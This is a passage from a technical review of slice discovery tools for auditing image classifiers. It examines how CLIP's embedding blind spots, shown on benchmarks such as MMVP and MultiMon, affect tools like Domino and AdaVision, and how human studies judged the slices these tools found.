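where lᵢ is the audited model's loss on image i, n is the number of images, and qᵢⱼ marks nearest neighbours as in the coherence score. The first sum is large when the selected images have high losses, and the second when they are one another's neighbours. The user sets λ, the weight on coherence, and α, the largest share of the images that a slice may contain. Yu and colleagues link each image to ten neighbours, so a coherence score of 8 means that, on average, eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice.

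A higher λ can bring in images that the audited model gets right because they lie near ones it gets wrong. For photographs of people with blond hair, raising λ from 0.8 to 2 increased the coherence score from 3.71 to 8.09, but also the model's accuracy on the slice from 18.1% to 33.8%. Yu and colleagues choose the λ that maximises coherence, as long as accuracy on the slice stays well below overall accuracy. The embedding therefore affects which images are selected, how λ is set and the final score.

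One experiment compared three image encoders: CLIP's vision transformer, CLIP's ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels without captions. The audited model classified photographs of celebrities by whether the person had blond hair.

| Embedding | Accuracy on slice, blond | Coherence, blond | Accuracy on slice, not blond | Coherence, not blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 33.8% | 8.09 | 75.7% | 5.54 |
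| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 8.77 | 71.7% | 5.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on labels | 32.8% | 7.22 | 67.0% | 4.75 |
| All photographs in the class | 76.4% | | 98.2% | |

With all three embeddings, MCSD found groups on which the model did much worse than average. The accuracy figures are solid evidence of this because they depend only on the labels and the model's predictions. But the two versions of CLIP were trained on the same captions, so they probably share any blind spots that come from what captions leave out.

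The coherence scores are harder to interpret. If each score was computed in the embedding that MCSD used for the search, the rows are not directly comparable, because examples that are close together in one embedding may be far apart in another. If all the scores were computed with one version of CLIP, they measure only how coherent the slices are in CLIP's embedding space. Either way, the scores have the same blind spots as the embedding used to compute them.

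Yu and colleagues checked the measure by computing it for groups that are coherent by definition, such as all the men in a dataset, using random samples of 150 images from each group. On the celebrity photographs, the score was 0.07 for people in general, 0.17 for men and 0.13 for women. On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, it was 0.07 for patients in general and 0.08 for both men and women.

Dividing a group's score by the general score roughly measures how much more often an image's neighbours share its group than chance would predict. For the celebrities, the ratios are about 2.4 for men and 1.9 for women, close to the highest values possible for two groups that make up the whole dataset. For the X-rays, both ratios are about 1.1, whereas two equally large groups would each reach 2 if the embedding separated them completely. The published scores are rounded, so the true X-ray ratios could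 be somewhat higher or as low as 1.

In this embedding space, a slice containing only women's X-rays looks hardly more coherent than a random set of X-rays, even though its members share an easily named property. If a classifier failed on women, an evaluator relying on this score could reject the correct slice as incoherent. MCSD's own results on CheXpert involved a much more visible difference. The sample images from its slice of ill patients were all frontal views, and those from its slice of healthy patients were all side views.

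### Which slices each embedding finds

Average scores do not show which failures an embedding helps a tool find. Suppose Domino identifies 36% of the planted slices, its overall rate, with each of two embeddings. The second embedding adds nothing if Domino finds the same slices both times, but the two together cover 72% if it finds entirely different ones. The tie between CLIP and BiT on photographs is compatible with either case. Similarly, Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 with CLIP to 0.80 with the audited model's activations, but the switch may have lost some failures found with CLIP and added more than 16 percentage points of new ones.

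Plumb and colleagues knew which features defined each planted failure, but they give only overall rates for the embedding swap, so it is unclear whether CLIP's misses were concentrated in failures that involved position, texture or some other feature. An experimenter could settle this by recording whether the tool found each planted failure with each embedding. Domino's fit starts from random noise, so two runs with the same embedding may disagree, and the experimenter would need repeated runs to measure how often. Failures that Domino regularly found with BiT and regularly missed with CLIP would be good candidates for CLIP's blind spots.

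A higher score after an embedding swap does not prove that the old embedding had lost the information, because the swap can also repair a failure of the algorithm. Plumb and colleagues recount that GEORGE struggled to find a well-known failure, on men with blond hair, unless it used the representation of an external model. Yet when they reduced a classifier's activations to two dimensions with scvis and plotted them, the blond men were clearly visible. The activations probably contained the information in a form that GEORGE's clustering could not use.

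Plumb and colleagues looked in such plots for nine previously reported slices and could see eight. They could not see the slice of tiger cat pictures that were not close-ups of the face, which Barlow had found with a separate, robustly trained network. The plot instead showed that the classifier had trouble with grey tiger cats indoors. The audited model's activations may represent close-ups poorly, or scvis may have discarded the difference when it reduced the activations to two dimensions.

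## Direct tests of what CLIP fails to represent

Swapping embeddings shows how often a tool succeeds with each one, but it rarely shows which differences an embedding misses. Other researchers have skipped slice discovery and searched directly for inputs that CLIP embeds almost identically but people can easily tell apart.

### Images that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for CLIP-blind pairs: visibly different images whose CLIP embeddings are nearly the same. Nobody can compare every pair in a large collection by eye, so they used a second network, DINOv2, to judge whether two images differ. DINOv2 learned from images alone, without captions. They took images from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection, and kept pairs for which

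cos_CLIP(x, x′) > 0.95 and cos_DINOv2(x, x′) < 0.6,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings in the named network. If two clearly different images have almost the same embedding, that embedding must describe at least one of them ambiguously.

The researchers then inspected the pairs and worked out what CLIP had overlooked in each. They wrote questions about these details, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. It tests multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would give a score of 25%.

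In late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing. LLaVA, an open model that uses CLIP to encode images, got 5.5%, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got between 91% and 96% of the pairs right.

A score far below 25% is a sign that the model cannot tell the paired images apart, rather than that it guessed unluckily. If the two questions in a pair have the same wording and opposite answers, such a model will give the same answer to both, so it will get half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

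GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of specific features, state (such as whether a flag is blowing), count, position relative to other things, colour, structure, text, and viewpoint (camera angle). Tong, Liu and colleagues built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test CLIP-style models without a language model attached. It has 15 image pairs for each pattern and a short description of every image. A model must match both images in a pair to the right descriptions.

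The version of OpenAI's CLIP used to find the pairs scored 19.3%. The best of the ten models tested scored 39.3%, and the largest, with five billion parameters, scored 33.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state.

The comparison favors the other models because Tong, Liu and colleagues chose the pairs for having confused OpenAI's CLIP, which partly explains CLIP's low score. Another encoder may do better on these pairs but confuse others that nobody has looked for.

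### Later encoders and multimodal models

Those scores date from before 2025, and researchers have since tried to repair the encoder. One approach uses unCLIP, an image generator that takes a CLIP embedding and tries to reproduce the image it came from. Details that the generator gets wrong may be missing from the embedding. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, turn this into a way of training the encoder. They freeze the generator G and adjust CLIP's image encoder f to minimise the average of

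‖ε − G(xₜ, t, f(x))‖²,

where xₜ is the image x after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise, and G estimates that noise with the help of the embedding f(x). The more the embedding contains about the image, the better the estimate can be.

Freezing the generator keeps the new embeddings close to the space CLIP's text encoder uses. When Li and colleagues also trained the generator, reconstruction improved slightly, but the MMVP-VLM score fell from 32.6% to 27.4%.

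In *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) also trained the encoder through a frozen generator. They added a requirement that the generator respond more similarly to two versions of one image than to different images. They applied this method to OpenAI's CLIP and to SigLIP, a CLIP-style model trained with a different loss. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs per pattern each model got right, converted from the published percentages.

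| Pattern | CLIP | un²CLIP | Han and colleagues, from CLIP | SigLIP | Han and colleagues, from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Specific features | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| State | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Count | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Position | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Colour | 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Structure | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
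| Viewpoint | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| All 135 pairs | 26 (19%) | 44 (33%) | 45 (33%) | 51 (38%) | 58 (43%) |

Performance on orientation and position, the patterns closest to the mug-handle example, hardly improved. This agrees with SpotCheck, where tools were less likely to find failures involving position.

Differences of one or two pairs mean little, however. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, note that a single pair changes a pattern's score by 6.67 points, and they draw no conclusions from individual patterns. When they trained a smaller CLIP three times with the same method, the overall scores had a standard deviation of three points, or about four pairs. The gain of 18 pairs by un²CLIP is much larger than that, but its drop from two pairs to none on orientation could easily be chance.

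A model that captures more detail can be worse at classifying objects. Without further training, un²CLIP classifies 62.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.5% for the original CLIP, according to published figures that Wang and colleagues collected. A slice discovery tool that switched to un²CLIP might separate images better by fine detail but worse by the kind of object they show.

Newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 do better than OpenAI's CLIP as components of multimodal models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which used the same image size and language model for both, a SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 53.1 over 11 general benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for OpenAI's CLIP. These benchmarks do not consist of pairs that an encoder confuses, so the result does not show that SigLIP 2 has fewer blind spots.

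Multimodal models now do much better on MMVP. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) reports scores of 77.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 84.7% for GPT-4o and 86.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5's score matches 259 correct answers out of 300, so it probably counts single questions, where guessing would score 50%. Even if each of the 41 wrong answers were in a different pair, GPT-5 would have 73% of the pairs right, nearly twice GPT-4V's share. Some of the gain may come from training on the questions, which have been public since 2024. Recent multimodal models, including GPT-5, still make many errors on *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which uses different tasks.

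This progress is weak evidence about slice discovery, because a multimodal model can draw on hundreds of feature vectors for one image (256 in the original LLaVA), whereas Domino receives only one. That single vector may lack details that the larger set retains.

### Sentences that CLIP confuses

The search for CLIP-blind pairs grew out of earlier work on text. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presents MultiMon, a system that looks for sentences that CLIP's text encoder confuses.

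It first compares every pair of sentences in a collection. It then discards pairs whose similarity is 0.7 or higher under DistilRoBERTa, a text model unrelated to CLIP, and keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. One such pair might be "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".

A language model then reads the 150 pairs and describes general patterns in them. Across two collections of captions and other sentences, GPT-4 found 14 patterns, including negation, spatial relations, and quantifiers such as "few" and "many". Language models that weren't given the pairs produced only two of the 14, so the patterns came largely from the data rather than from what the models had already learned about CLIP.

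Finally, a language model writes new pairs to fit each description, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too. When a pair's CLIP similarity was above 0.88, image generators tended to produce pictures that people could not tell apart. For 12 of the 14 patterns, at least half of the new pairs were above that level. In a manual check, five image generators made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline.

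These failures matter for the description step of Domino and of the method of Jain and colleagues. If the text encoder gives "a chest X-ray with a drain" and "a chest X-ray without a drain" similar embeddings, a tool may rank the two phrases close together despite their opposite meanings. The finding applies most directly to tools that use CLIP as released. Domino's text encoders for X-rays were trained on reports in which radiologists often note that something is absent, and may handle negation differently.

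Tong, Jones and Steinhardt note that MultiMon, unlike slice discovery methods, needs no true labels and generates its own descriptions. But it searches for weaknesses in CLIP rather than in a model being audited.

### What disagreement can find

Both searches look for pairs of inputs that one network represents as similar and another represents as different. A person or a language model then works out what the first network failed to represent. The method needs no list of properties to test, so it can find weaknesses that nobody suspected.

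Comparing CLIP with a second model cannot reveal a difference that neither model represents. If two chest X-rays differ only in a thin tube and neither CLIP nor DINOv2 separates them, their DINOv2 similarity will be high and the filter will discard the pair as a near-duplicate. The text search ran a similar risk with negation, since earlier research had found that BERT, a relative of DistilRoBERTa, handles negation poorly. DistilRoBERTa evidently separated enough sentences from their negations for the search to reveal CLIP's weakness.

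The pairs also have to exist in the collection. For example, the search can show that CLIP fails to represent which side a mug's handle is on only if the collection contains two photographs of similar mugs in similar settings with the handles on opposite sides. If the photographs differ in other ways that CLIP represents, their similarity will probably fall below 0.95. Because the search keeps only extreme cases, the number of pairs it finds does not measure how common blind spots are.

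A developer could adapt the method by replacing DINOv2 with the audited model. The search would look for pairs of images with the same label and nearly the same CLIP embedding, where the audited model is confidently right about one and confidently wrong about the other. Some pairs would reflect random quirks of the model, but if the two images differed in the same way across many pairs, the developer would have found a likely failure slice that CLIP embeddings obscure. A person would still have to identify that difference, because CLIP could not supply a phrase describing it.

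### Missing information and unused information

An embedding can encode the difference between two images even when their cosine similarity is high. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are still about 0.32 apart. In a space of 768 dimensions, vectors spread evenly in all directions have a standard deviation of about 0.036 along any one of them. Suppose images of dogs facing left were consistently shifted from images of dogs facing right by a tenth of the 0.32 along one direction. The two groups would then be nearly one standard deviation apart along it, and a tool that was given this direction could find a fairly pure slice. Real CLIP embeddings are not spread evenly, so these numbers are only an illustration.

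When CLIP fails to match an image with its description, the information may still be in its embeddings. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of attribute binding, which means recording which object in a scene has which attribute. If an embedding were just the sum of contributions for "orange", "square", "blue" and "triangle", an orange square with a blue triangle would have the same embedding as a blue square with an orange triangle. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues from geometry that a space like CLIP's cannot separate such scenes. The argument assumes, among other things, that an attribute shifts an object's embedding only slightly and that each attribute's text is equally close to both objects.

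Koishigarina and colleagues, however, could read the bindings from CLIP's image embeddings with linear classifiers. As a check, they repeated the test on image embeddings made to behave like an unordered bag of words, and accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.66. Having many dimensions therefore doesn't explain the original result on its own. CLIP evidently violates one or more of the assumptions behind the geometric argument, at least for simple scenes with two objects.

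A classifier used in this way is called a probe. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes the two possibilities more clearly. One probe learns to recognise single concepts, such as a colour, and another learns to recognise whole objects, such as an orange square. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the embedding records which colours are present, but a linear classifier cannot read from it which object has which colour.

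CLIP's image embeddings seem to encode object counts weakly, and its matching of images to text seems to reflect them even more weakly. Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen image features to count objects in computer-generated scenes. The classifiers were right 41% of the time with OpenAI's larger CLIP and 68% with SigLIP. Retraining CLIP for one pass through three million image-text pairs raised its accuracy from 41% to 52%, but the model still got two of the 15 counting pairs right on MMVP-VLM. Fifteen pairs are too few to prove that the extra information went unused, but the result shows that classifier accuracy can rise without a higher MMVP-VLM counting score.

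The evidence on orientation is thinner. In one example from Li and colleagues, the generator recovers an object's direction from the retrained embedding but not from the original. Yet un²CLIP matched none of the 15 orientation pairs with their descriptions. The retrained embedding may contain the direction in a form that CLIP's unchanged text encoder cannot match. One example cannot establish this, and a probe trained on many images labelled by direction would be a better test.

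If the embedding lacks the information, a developer needs another embedding or a person to look at the images, but a different algorithm may be enough if the information is present but weak.

### When the audited model also uses CLIP

Many systems contain CLIP, so a developer may audit a model with the same encoder that the model relies on. If the tool and the model both miss a difference between inputs, whether the failure stays completely hidden depends on whether that difference affects the correct answer.

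Suppose the audited model is a small classifier h that receives only the CLIP embedding z and has to detect mugs. Let A again be the side of the handle. If A is independent of z among mugs, then

P(h(z) ≠ y | A, y = mug) = P(h(z) ≠ y | y = mug).

If CLIP does not represent which side a mug's handle is on, a classifier that takes only CLIP embeddings as input misses mugs with the handle on the left as often as other mugs. Handle position then does not define a failure slice for the tool to miss. A classifier that processes the pixels itself is riskier, because it can respond to handle position and fail on a group that the tool cannot detect.

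The shared blind spot causes errors when the missed difference changes the correct answer. Suppose the task is to say which side a mug's handle is on. If two mugs have handles on opposite sides but nearly identical embeddings, the classifier gives both the same answer and gets at least one wrong. The labels record the side, so the confusion matrix can reveal a classifier that always answers "right". CLIP's embeddings don't help explain the errors, because they are nearly the same for the mugs the classifier gets wrong as for those it gets right. Such errors are easiest to overlook when they make up a small part of a larger task, for example when only a few of the questions given to a multimodal model are about direction.

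Multimodal models seem to inherit CLIP's weaknesses, but the evidence is weak. Across the nine patterns, Tong, Liu and colleagues found that CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with LLaVA-1.5's and 0.71 with InstructBLIP's, both of which are built on CLIP. But the correlation was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, which the paper does not list among the models built on CLIP. There are also only nine patterns, and some of them may be hard for any model.

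Changing the encoder gives better evidence. When Tong, Liu and colleagues added DINOv2's features to CLIP's in the original LLaVA, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 16.7% without hurting its ability to follow instructions. This doubled the number of visual features, but that alone does not explain the gain, because taking more CLIP features from a larger image raised the score only to 6.0%. Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with un²CLIP in a version of LLaVA-1.5, and the score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%. At least some of the errors therefore came from the encoder. An auditor who suspects such errors would do better not to use the same encoder to group them.

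### An experiment that would test slice discovery

MMVP tests multimodal models on question answering, MMVP-VLM tests whether images match descriptions, and MultiMon compares sentences, so none of these results measures slice discovery. A slice discovery method also has the labels and the audited model's predictions, so it might find a failure despite a weak embedding.

An experiment could connect the two by planting a failure on a difference that CLIP is known to represent poorly. The side of a mug's handle would be a convenient choice, because mirroring a photograph changes the side and little else, provided that the mug has no writing on it. The experiment would need the following steps:

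1. Collect photographs of mugs, add a mirrored copy of each, and measure how well a probe can read the handle's side from the embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2.
2. Train a classifier to detect mugs, with the wrong label on every mug whose handle is on the left, and without the random mirroring that many training procedures use. Check that it fails on new mugs of that kind.
3. Plant a second failure, of the same size and with the same error rates, on a property that CLIP represents well, such as colour, in a separate classifier.
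4. Run Domino on both classifiers with CLIP, with DINOv2 and with the classifier's own activations, and tune γ separately for each embedding. Repeat every run with different random starts.
5. Compare the purity of the slices with what the labels and predictions alone would allow, and ask people who do not know the planted property to name what each slice has in common.

If Domino found the colour failure with CLIP but found the handle failure only with the other embeddings, CLIP's blind spot would be the likely cause. If the probe could predict the handle's side from CLIP's embedding and Domino still missed the failure, the algorithm or the compression would be at fault. Domino might also find the handle failure with CLIP, so the test should include a version with a rarer property and a smaller difference in error rates, where the failure would not be obvious from a list of the errors.

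## Checks by people and on new images

Experimenters can plant failures to test whether a tool finds them. A developer auditing an ordinary model doesn't know its failures in advance, but can check a conclusion about where it fails by testing the model on other images that fit that conclusion.

### What people concluded from the slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran such a check with 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning. They trained a ResNet-18 on 15% of the COCO photographs and planted no failures. On the 75% set aside for testing, they ran Domino with CLIP embeddings and PlaneSpot with the audited model's activations, separately for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted an error whenever the model missed the object. Each tool supplied four slices per object, and a baseline supplied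 four random samples of errors per object, for a total of 60 slices.

Participants saw 20 images from each slice, with the errors outlined in red, and 40 random images of the same object for context. They did not know which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described in writing one group of images on which they believed the model did badly, marked the images that matched the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

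To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a generic description, such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs.

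By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was significant (p < 0.001), and it remained significant when the required gap varied from 10 to 40 points. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The study therefore shows that CLIP-based groups can help people find natural failures, but not that they work better than groups based on the audited model's activations.

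The p-values are probably somewhat too small because the test treated every hypothesis as a separate observation, although three people described each slice and each method supplied only 20 slices. The test photographs also came from the same images that the tools had searched, and Johnson and colleagues do not mention removing the 20 that participants had seen. This overlap could have raised the share of correct hypotheses, but it is unlikely to explain Domino's lead, because the random samples contained only errors and would have benefited too.

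### Coherent slices can mislead

Participants found the tools' slices easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors.

But descriptions that fitted more of a slice's images were no more likely to be correct. For the two tools, the number of matching images had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap (p = 0.47). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the tools' slices. With roughly 85 hypotheses, a modest relationship is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

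A tool that looks for errors may return only the misses from a group on which the model mostly does well, a danger Plumb and colleagues illustrated with zebras and people. The slice is then coherent, but it is wrong to conclude that the model does badly on the whole group, even if CLIP represents the shared property correctly.

A developer can catch this mistake by looking at the model's successes as well as its errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) addresses the same problem with SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example fitting a stated criterion. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses for such a tool to test. Zhang et al. build a related check into the definition of a slice in GH-ESD. They score how strongly each object fits a hypothesis, from 0 to 1, and count the hypothesis as a systematic failure only if errors become more common as the score rises.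 A property that is equally common among the model's errors and its successes would fail this test. However, the test could also reject a correct hypothesis if the model that assigns the scores cannot recognise the property.

People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Even this standard was generous, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators considered them synonymous. All three participants described one slice as "broccoli on pizza", but most slices had no such obvious interpretation.

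This disagreement could help reveal blind spots. If CLIP does not represent a property, a slice may contain it only as one pattern among several, and three readers are more likely than one to notice it. They would still need to test each suggestion against other images from the dataset, which several participants asked to see while writing their descriptions.

### Domino's phrases on images from the web

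AdaVision, a tool that Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, introduced, lets people test their ideas as they go. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a web collection of five billion images. The audited model processes them, and the user marks some of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked images, preferably failures. If a is the combined embedding of those images, t the embedding of the description and θ the angle between them, the new query is

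q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) · a + sin(λθ) · t] / sin θ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the query is the description alone, and at λ = 0 it is the images alone. A language model, GPT-3, also suggests further descriptions to try.

In a study with 40 users, 28 found at least one description that produced many failures, compared with 16 when they used a version without this feedback. But the search moves through CLIP's embedding space, so it can focus only on differences that CLIP represents. Users have to notice any other differences in the retrieved images or think of them on their own.

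Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. They audited ViT-H/14, a large and accurate classifier, and ResNet-50, a smaller one. Domino grouped ImageNet's validation images and described the groups in one of two ways. The BERT variant chose among automatically generated phrases, as the original Domino did. In the variant Gao and colleagues created, the captioning model OFA described the images in a group and CLIP picked the caption closest to the group's average.

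Across both audited models, 61.6% of the descriptions from the BERT variant and 33.3% of those from the OFA variant either made no sense or did not mention the class. Examples include "a photo of skiing at sandal" and, for lemons, "three oranges and an apple on a white background".

Gao and colleagues tested the remaining descriptions on images from LAION-5B. For each description, they used CLIP to retrieve images and labelled the first 50 that matched. They counted a failure when the classifier named something that was not in the picture. The table gives the average failure rates.

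| Images tested | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic description, such as "a photo of" the object | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino's descriptions, BERT variant | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino's descriptions, OFA variant | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision's descriptions | 28.47% | 56.93% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's failure rates are close to the baselines, but for ViT-H/14 that depends on which baseline is used. The ImageNet rate is a poor comparison because it counts an answer as wrong when the classifier correctly names a second object in the picture. The generic descriptions are a closer match because their images came from the same collection, through the same search, as the images for Domino's descriptions. ViT-H/14's failure rate was about six times as high with Domino's descriptions as with the generic ones, though the difference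 was only six or seven percentage points. ResNet-50's rate was five to ten points higher with Domino's descriptions.

Even this comparison may make Domino look better than it is. Any specific description is likely to retrieve less typical images than "a photo of a broom", and Gao and colleagues did not test randomly chosen specific descriptions. The averages for the BERT variant are also based on only about ten descriptions per classifier.

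A description can fit a group of misclassified images without explaining why the model failed on them. Domino's description of one group of misclassified brooms was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. A description that the OFA variant produced for ResNet-50, "a lemon with a smiley face drawn on it", was more successful. Gao and colleagues include the exact phrase in a separate list of topics on which they report high failure rates for ViT-H/14.

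### An uneven contest

AdaVision had several advantages over Domino in this comparison. Its users wrote or chose the descriptions and could revise them after seeing how the classifier did on new images. They searched a collection of five billion images, and the final test used the same collection and the same kind of search, although Gao and colleagues removed the images that users had already seen. Domino selected its phrases automatically, without using the classifier's results on new images.

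Domino also had very few errors to cluster. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, so at the failure rates in the table, ViT-H/14 would have made about six errors in each class and ResNet-50 about twelve. Domino divided each class into 25 candidate slices and returned five of them, but hardly any clustering algorithm could find five reliable patterns in six errors, whatever the embedding. With the usual weight on errors, γ = 10, the slices contained no errors, so Gao and colleagues raised γ to 40, a value that Domino's developers had used for ImageNet in a blog post.

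AdaVision's result seems sound. In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues collected images for the same 30 topics from Google Image Search, and ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of them, compared with 27.4% of another set of LAION-5B images. CLIP's choice of test images therefore explains little of AdaVision's high failure rates. Gao and colleagues did not repeat this check for Domino's descriptions.

AdaVision's lead also provides little evidence about CLIP's blind spots, because both tools rely on CLIP embeddings. AdaVision differed mainly in having human users and a supply of new images. A description that a person can test on new images works better than one generated automatically from a handful of errors, even when both rely on the same embedding.

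### Descriptions that left out race

In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) tested Domino on classifiers they had deliberately given weaknesses. One classifier told men from women in FairFace, a collection of face photographs. Its training data followed the population of Montana, so 92.8% of the faces were white, 6.4% Indian, 0.5% Asian and 0.3% Black. The classifier was 96.0% accurate on white faces and 90.0% accurate on Black faces.

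Domino returned slices of the majority group when the test images had the same racial mix as the training images, and it found some of the right slices when the mix was different. Its descriptions did not mention race in either case.

Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of data for the errors that Domino missed when the two mixes were the same, and simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Of 10,000 images with Montana's mix, only about 30 would show Black people. The classifier would get about three of those wrong, which is too few for any tool to do much with.

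CLIP's image embedding is unlikely to explain the missing descriptions either. The audited classifiers received only CLIP embeddings, so, as argued earlier, the accuracy gap is evidence that the embeddings carried information related to race. The more likely cause is how Domino selected phrases or which phrases were available to it. Zhang and colleagues do not report the phrase list or Domino's settings.

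Their own method, which tests a classifier on text embeddings instead of images, did identify Black faces as the group on which the classifier performed worst. But they had supplied race as one of the attributes to test, so the method did not have to discover it.

On other data, Domino's phrases were sometimes plainly wrong. For photographs of birds whose backgrounds misled the classifier, one phrase mentioned coast guards and another mammoths, though neither appeared in the pictures. In a test with drawings of coloured shapes, a classifier trained only on orange triangles and green squares failed almost every time on orange squares and green triangles. Domino grouped these failures, but its phrases did not mention the relevant attributes.

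Zhang and colleagues also fault Domino for missing pink triangles, a combination absent from the training data. Their own results contradict this criticism, because the classifier was right about 98.6% of the pink triangles. Their method had used text to predict an accuracy of only 50%, which was a false alarm.

These results come from a few example slices that Zhang and colleagues chose to display in a paper proposing a rival method. The results show that Domino can group the right images yet describe them badly, but they don't show how often this happens.

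### When CLIP chooses the test images

Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find the images on which they tested descriptions, as did Gao and colleagues. People then removed the images that did not match the descriptions, which protects the results from CLIP's most obvious mistakes. But they saw only the images that CLIP retrieved, which tend to be typical ones. The model that Johnson and colleagues audited detected broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli".

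The choice of comparison can therefore reverse the conclusion about a hypothesis. If the model detected broccoli in 65% of the photographs that matched a hypothesis, its accuracy would be 23 points lower than on the typical photographs but seven points higher than on all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the whole class as the comparison.

They also tried a contrastive search, which ranks images by how much better each fits the hypothesis than the generic description, much as Jain and colleagues subtract a generic caption. A standard search for "a photo of a giraffe and zebra" may mostly return images that look very much like giraffes but contain no zebra. In a trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the images returned by the contrastive search matched, compared with 48% for the standard search.

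| Search | Compared with | Hypotheses kept | Domino correct | PlaneSpot correct | Random errors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 typical images | 136 | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Standard | Whole class | 136 | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Contrastive | Whole class | 160 | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order of the three methods never changed, and Domino was always significantly better than random errors. The absolute figures varied so much that none should count as Domino's true success rate. The contrastive search probably gives figures that are too high, because it tends to find difficult images. In the trial, the model was correct on 30% of the matching images that the contrastive search returned, compared with 47% for the standard search.

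Johnson and colleagues also dropped 44 of the 180 hypotheses because the standard search found fewer than 15 matching images for each. At least 24 of these were dropped because of how the query used CLIP's embeddings, not because of CLIP's blind spots, since the contrastive search also used CLIP and left only 20 hypotheses without enough images. The other 20 may have involved properties that CLIP represents poorly, or described groups with fewer than 15 photographs in the dataset.

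The dropped hypotheses do not account for Domino's lead over random errors. The published percentages and the total of 70 correct hypotheses fit 32 correct out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors, although an appendix gives slightly different counts, which add up to 138 instead of 136. Even if every hypothesis dropped from Domino was wrong and every one dropped from random errors was right, Domino would still have 32 correct out of 60, against 27 for random errors. That margin would be small, though, and PlaneSpot could rank above or below both.

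The search could still remove the hypotheses that matter most here, those about properties that CLIP does not represent. The top 80 images for such a property would contain it about as often as the class as a whole. If a quarter of the class's images had the property, about 20 of the 80 would have it, which is enough for a test, but if only a tenth had it, about eight would, and the hypothesis would be dropped. An audit of this kind is therefore likely to leave out rare failures that CLIP does not represent, even when a participant has described them correctly.

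Labelling a random sample by hand avoids the problem but takes more work. A person would have to look through about 300 images to find 15 with a property that 5% of the images share. A keyword search, as with the Google images, takes less effort, but it works only if people mention the property in the text around their pictures. Gao and colleagues add that CLIP's search gets worse as descriptions become more complex, particularly when they involve relations between objects, and that it may work poorly on medical or satellite images.

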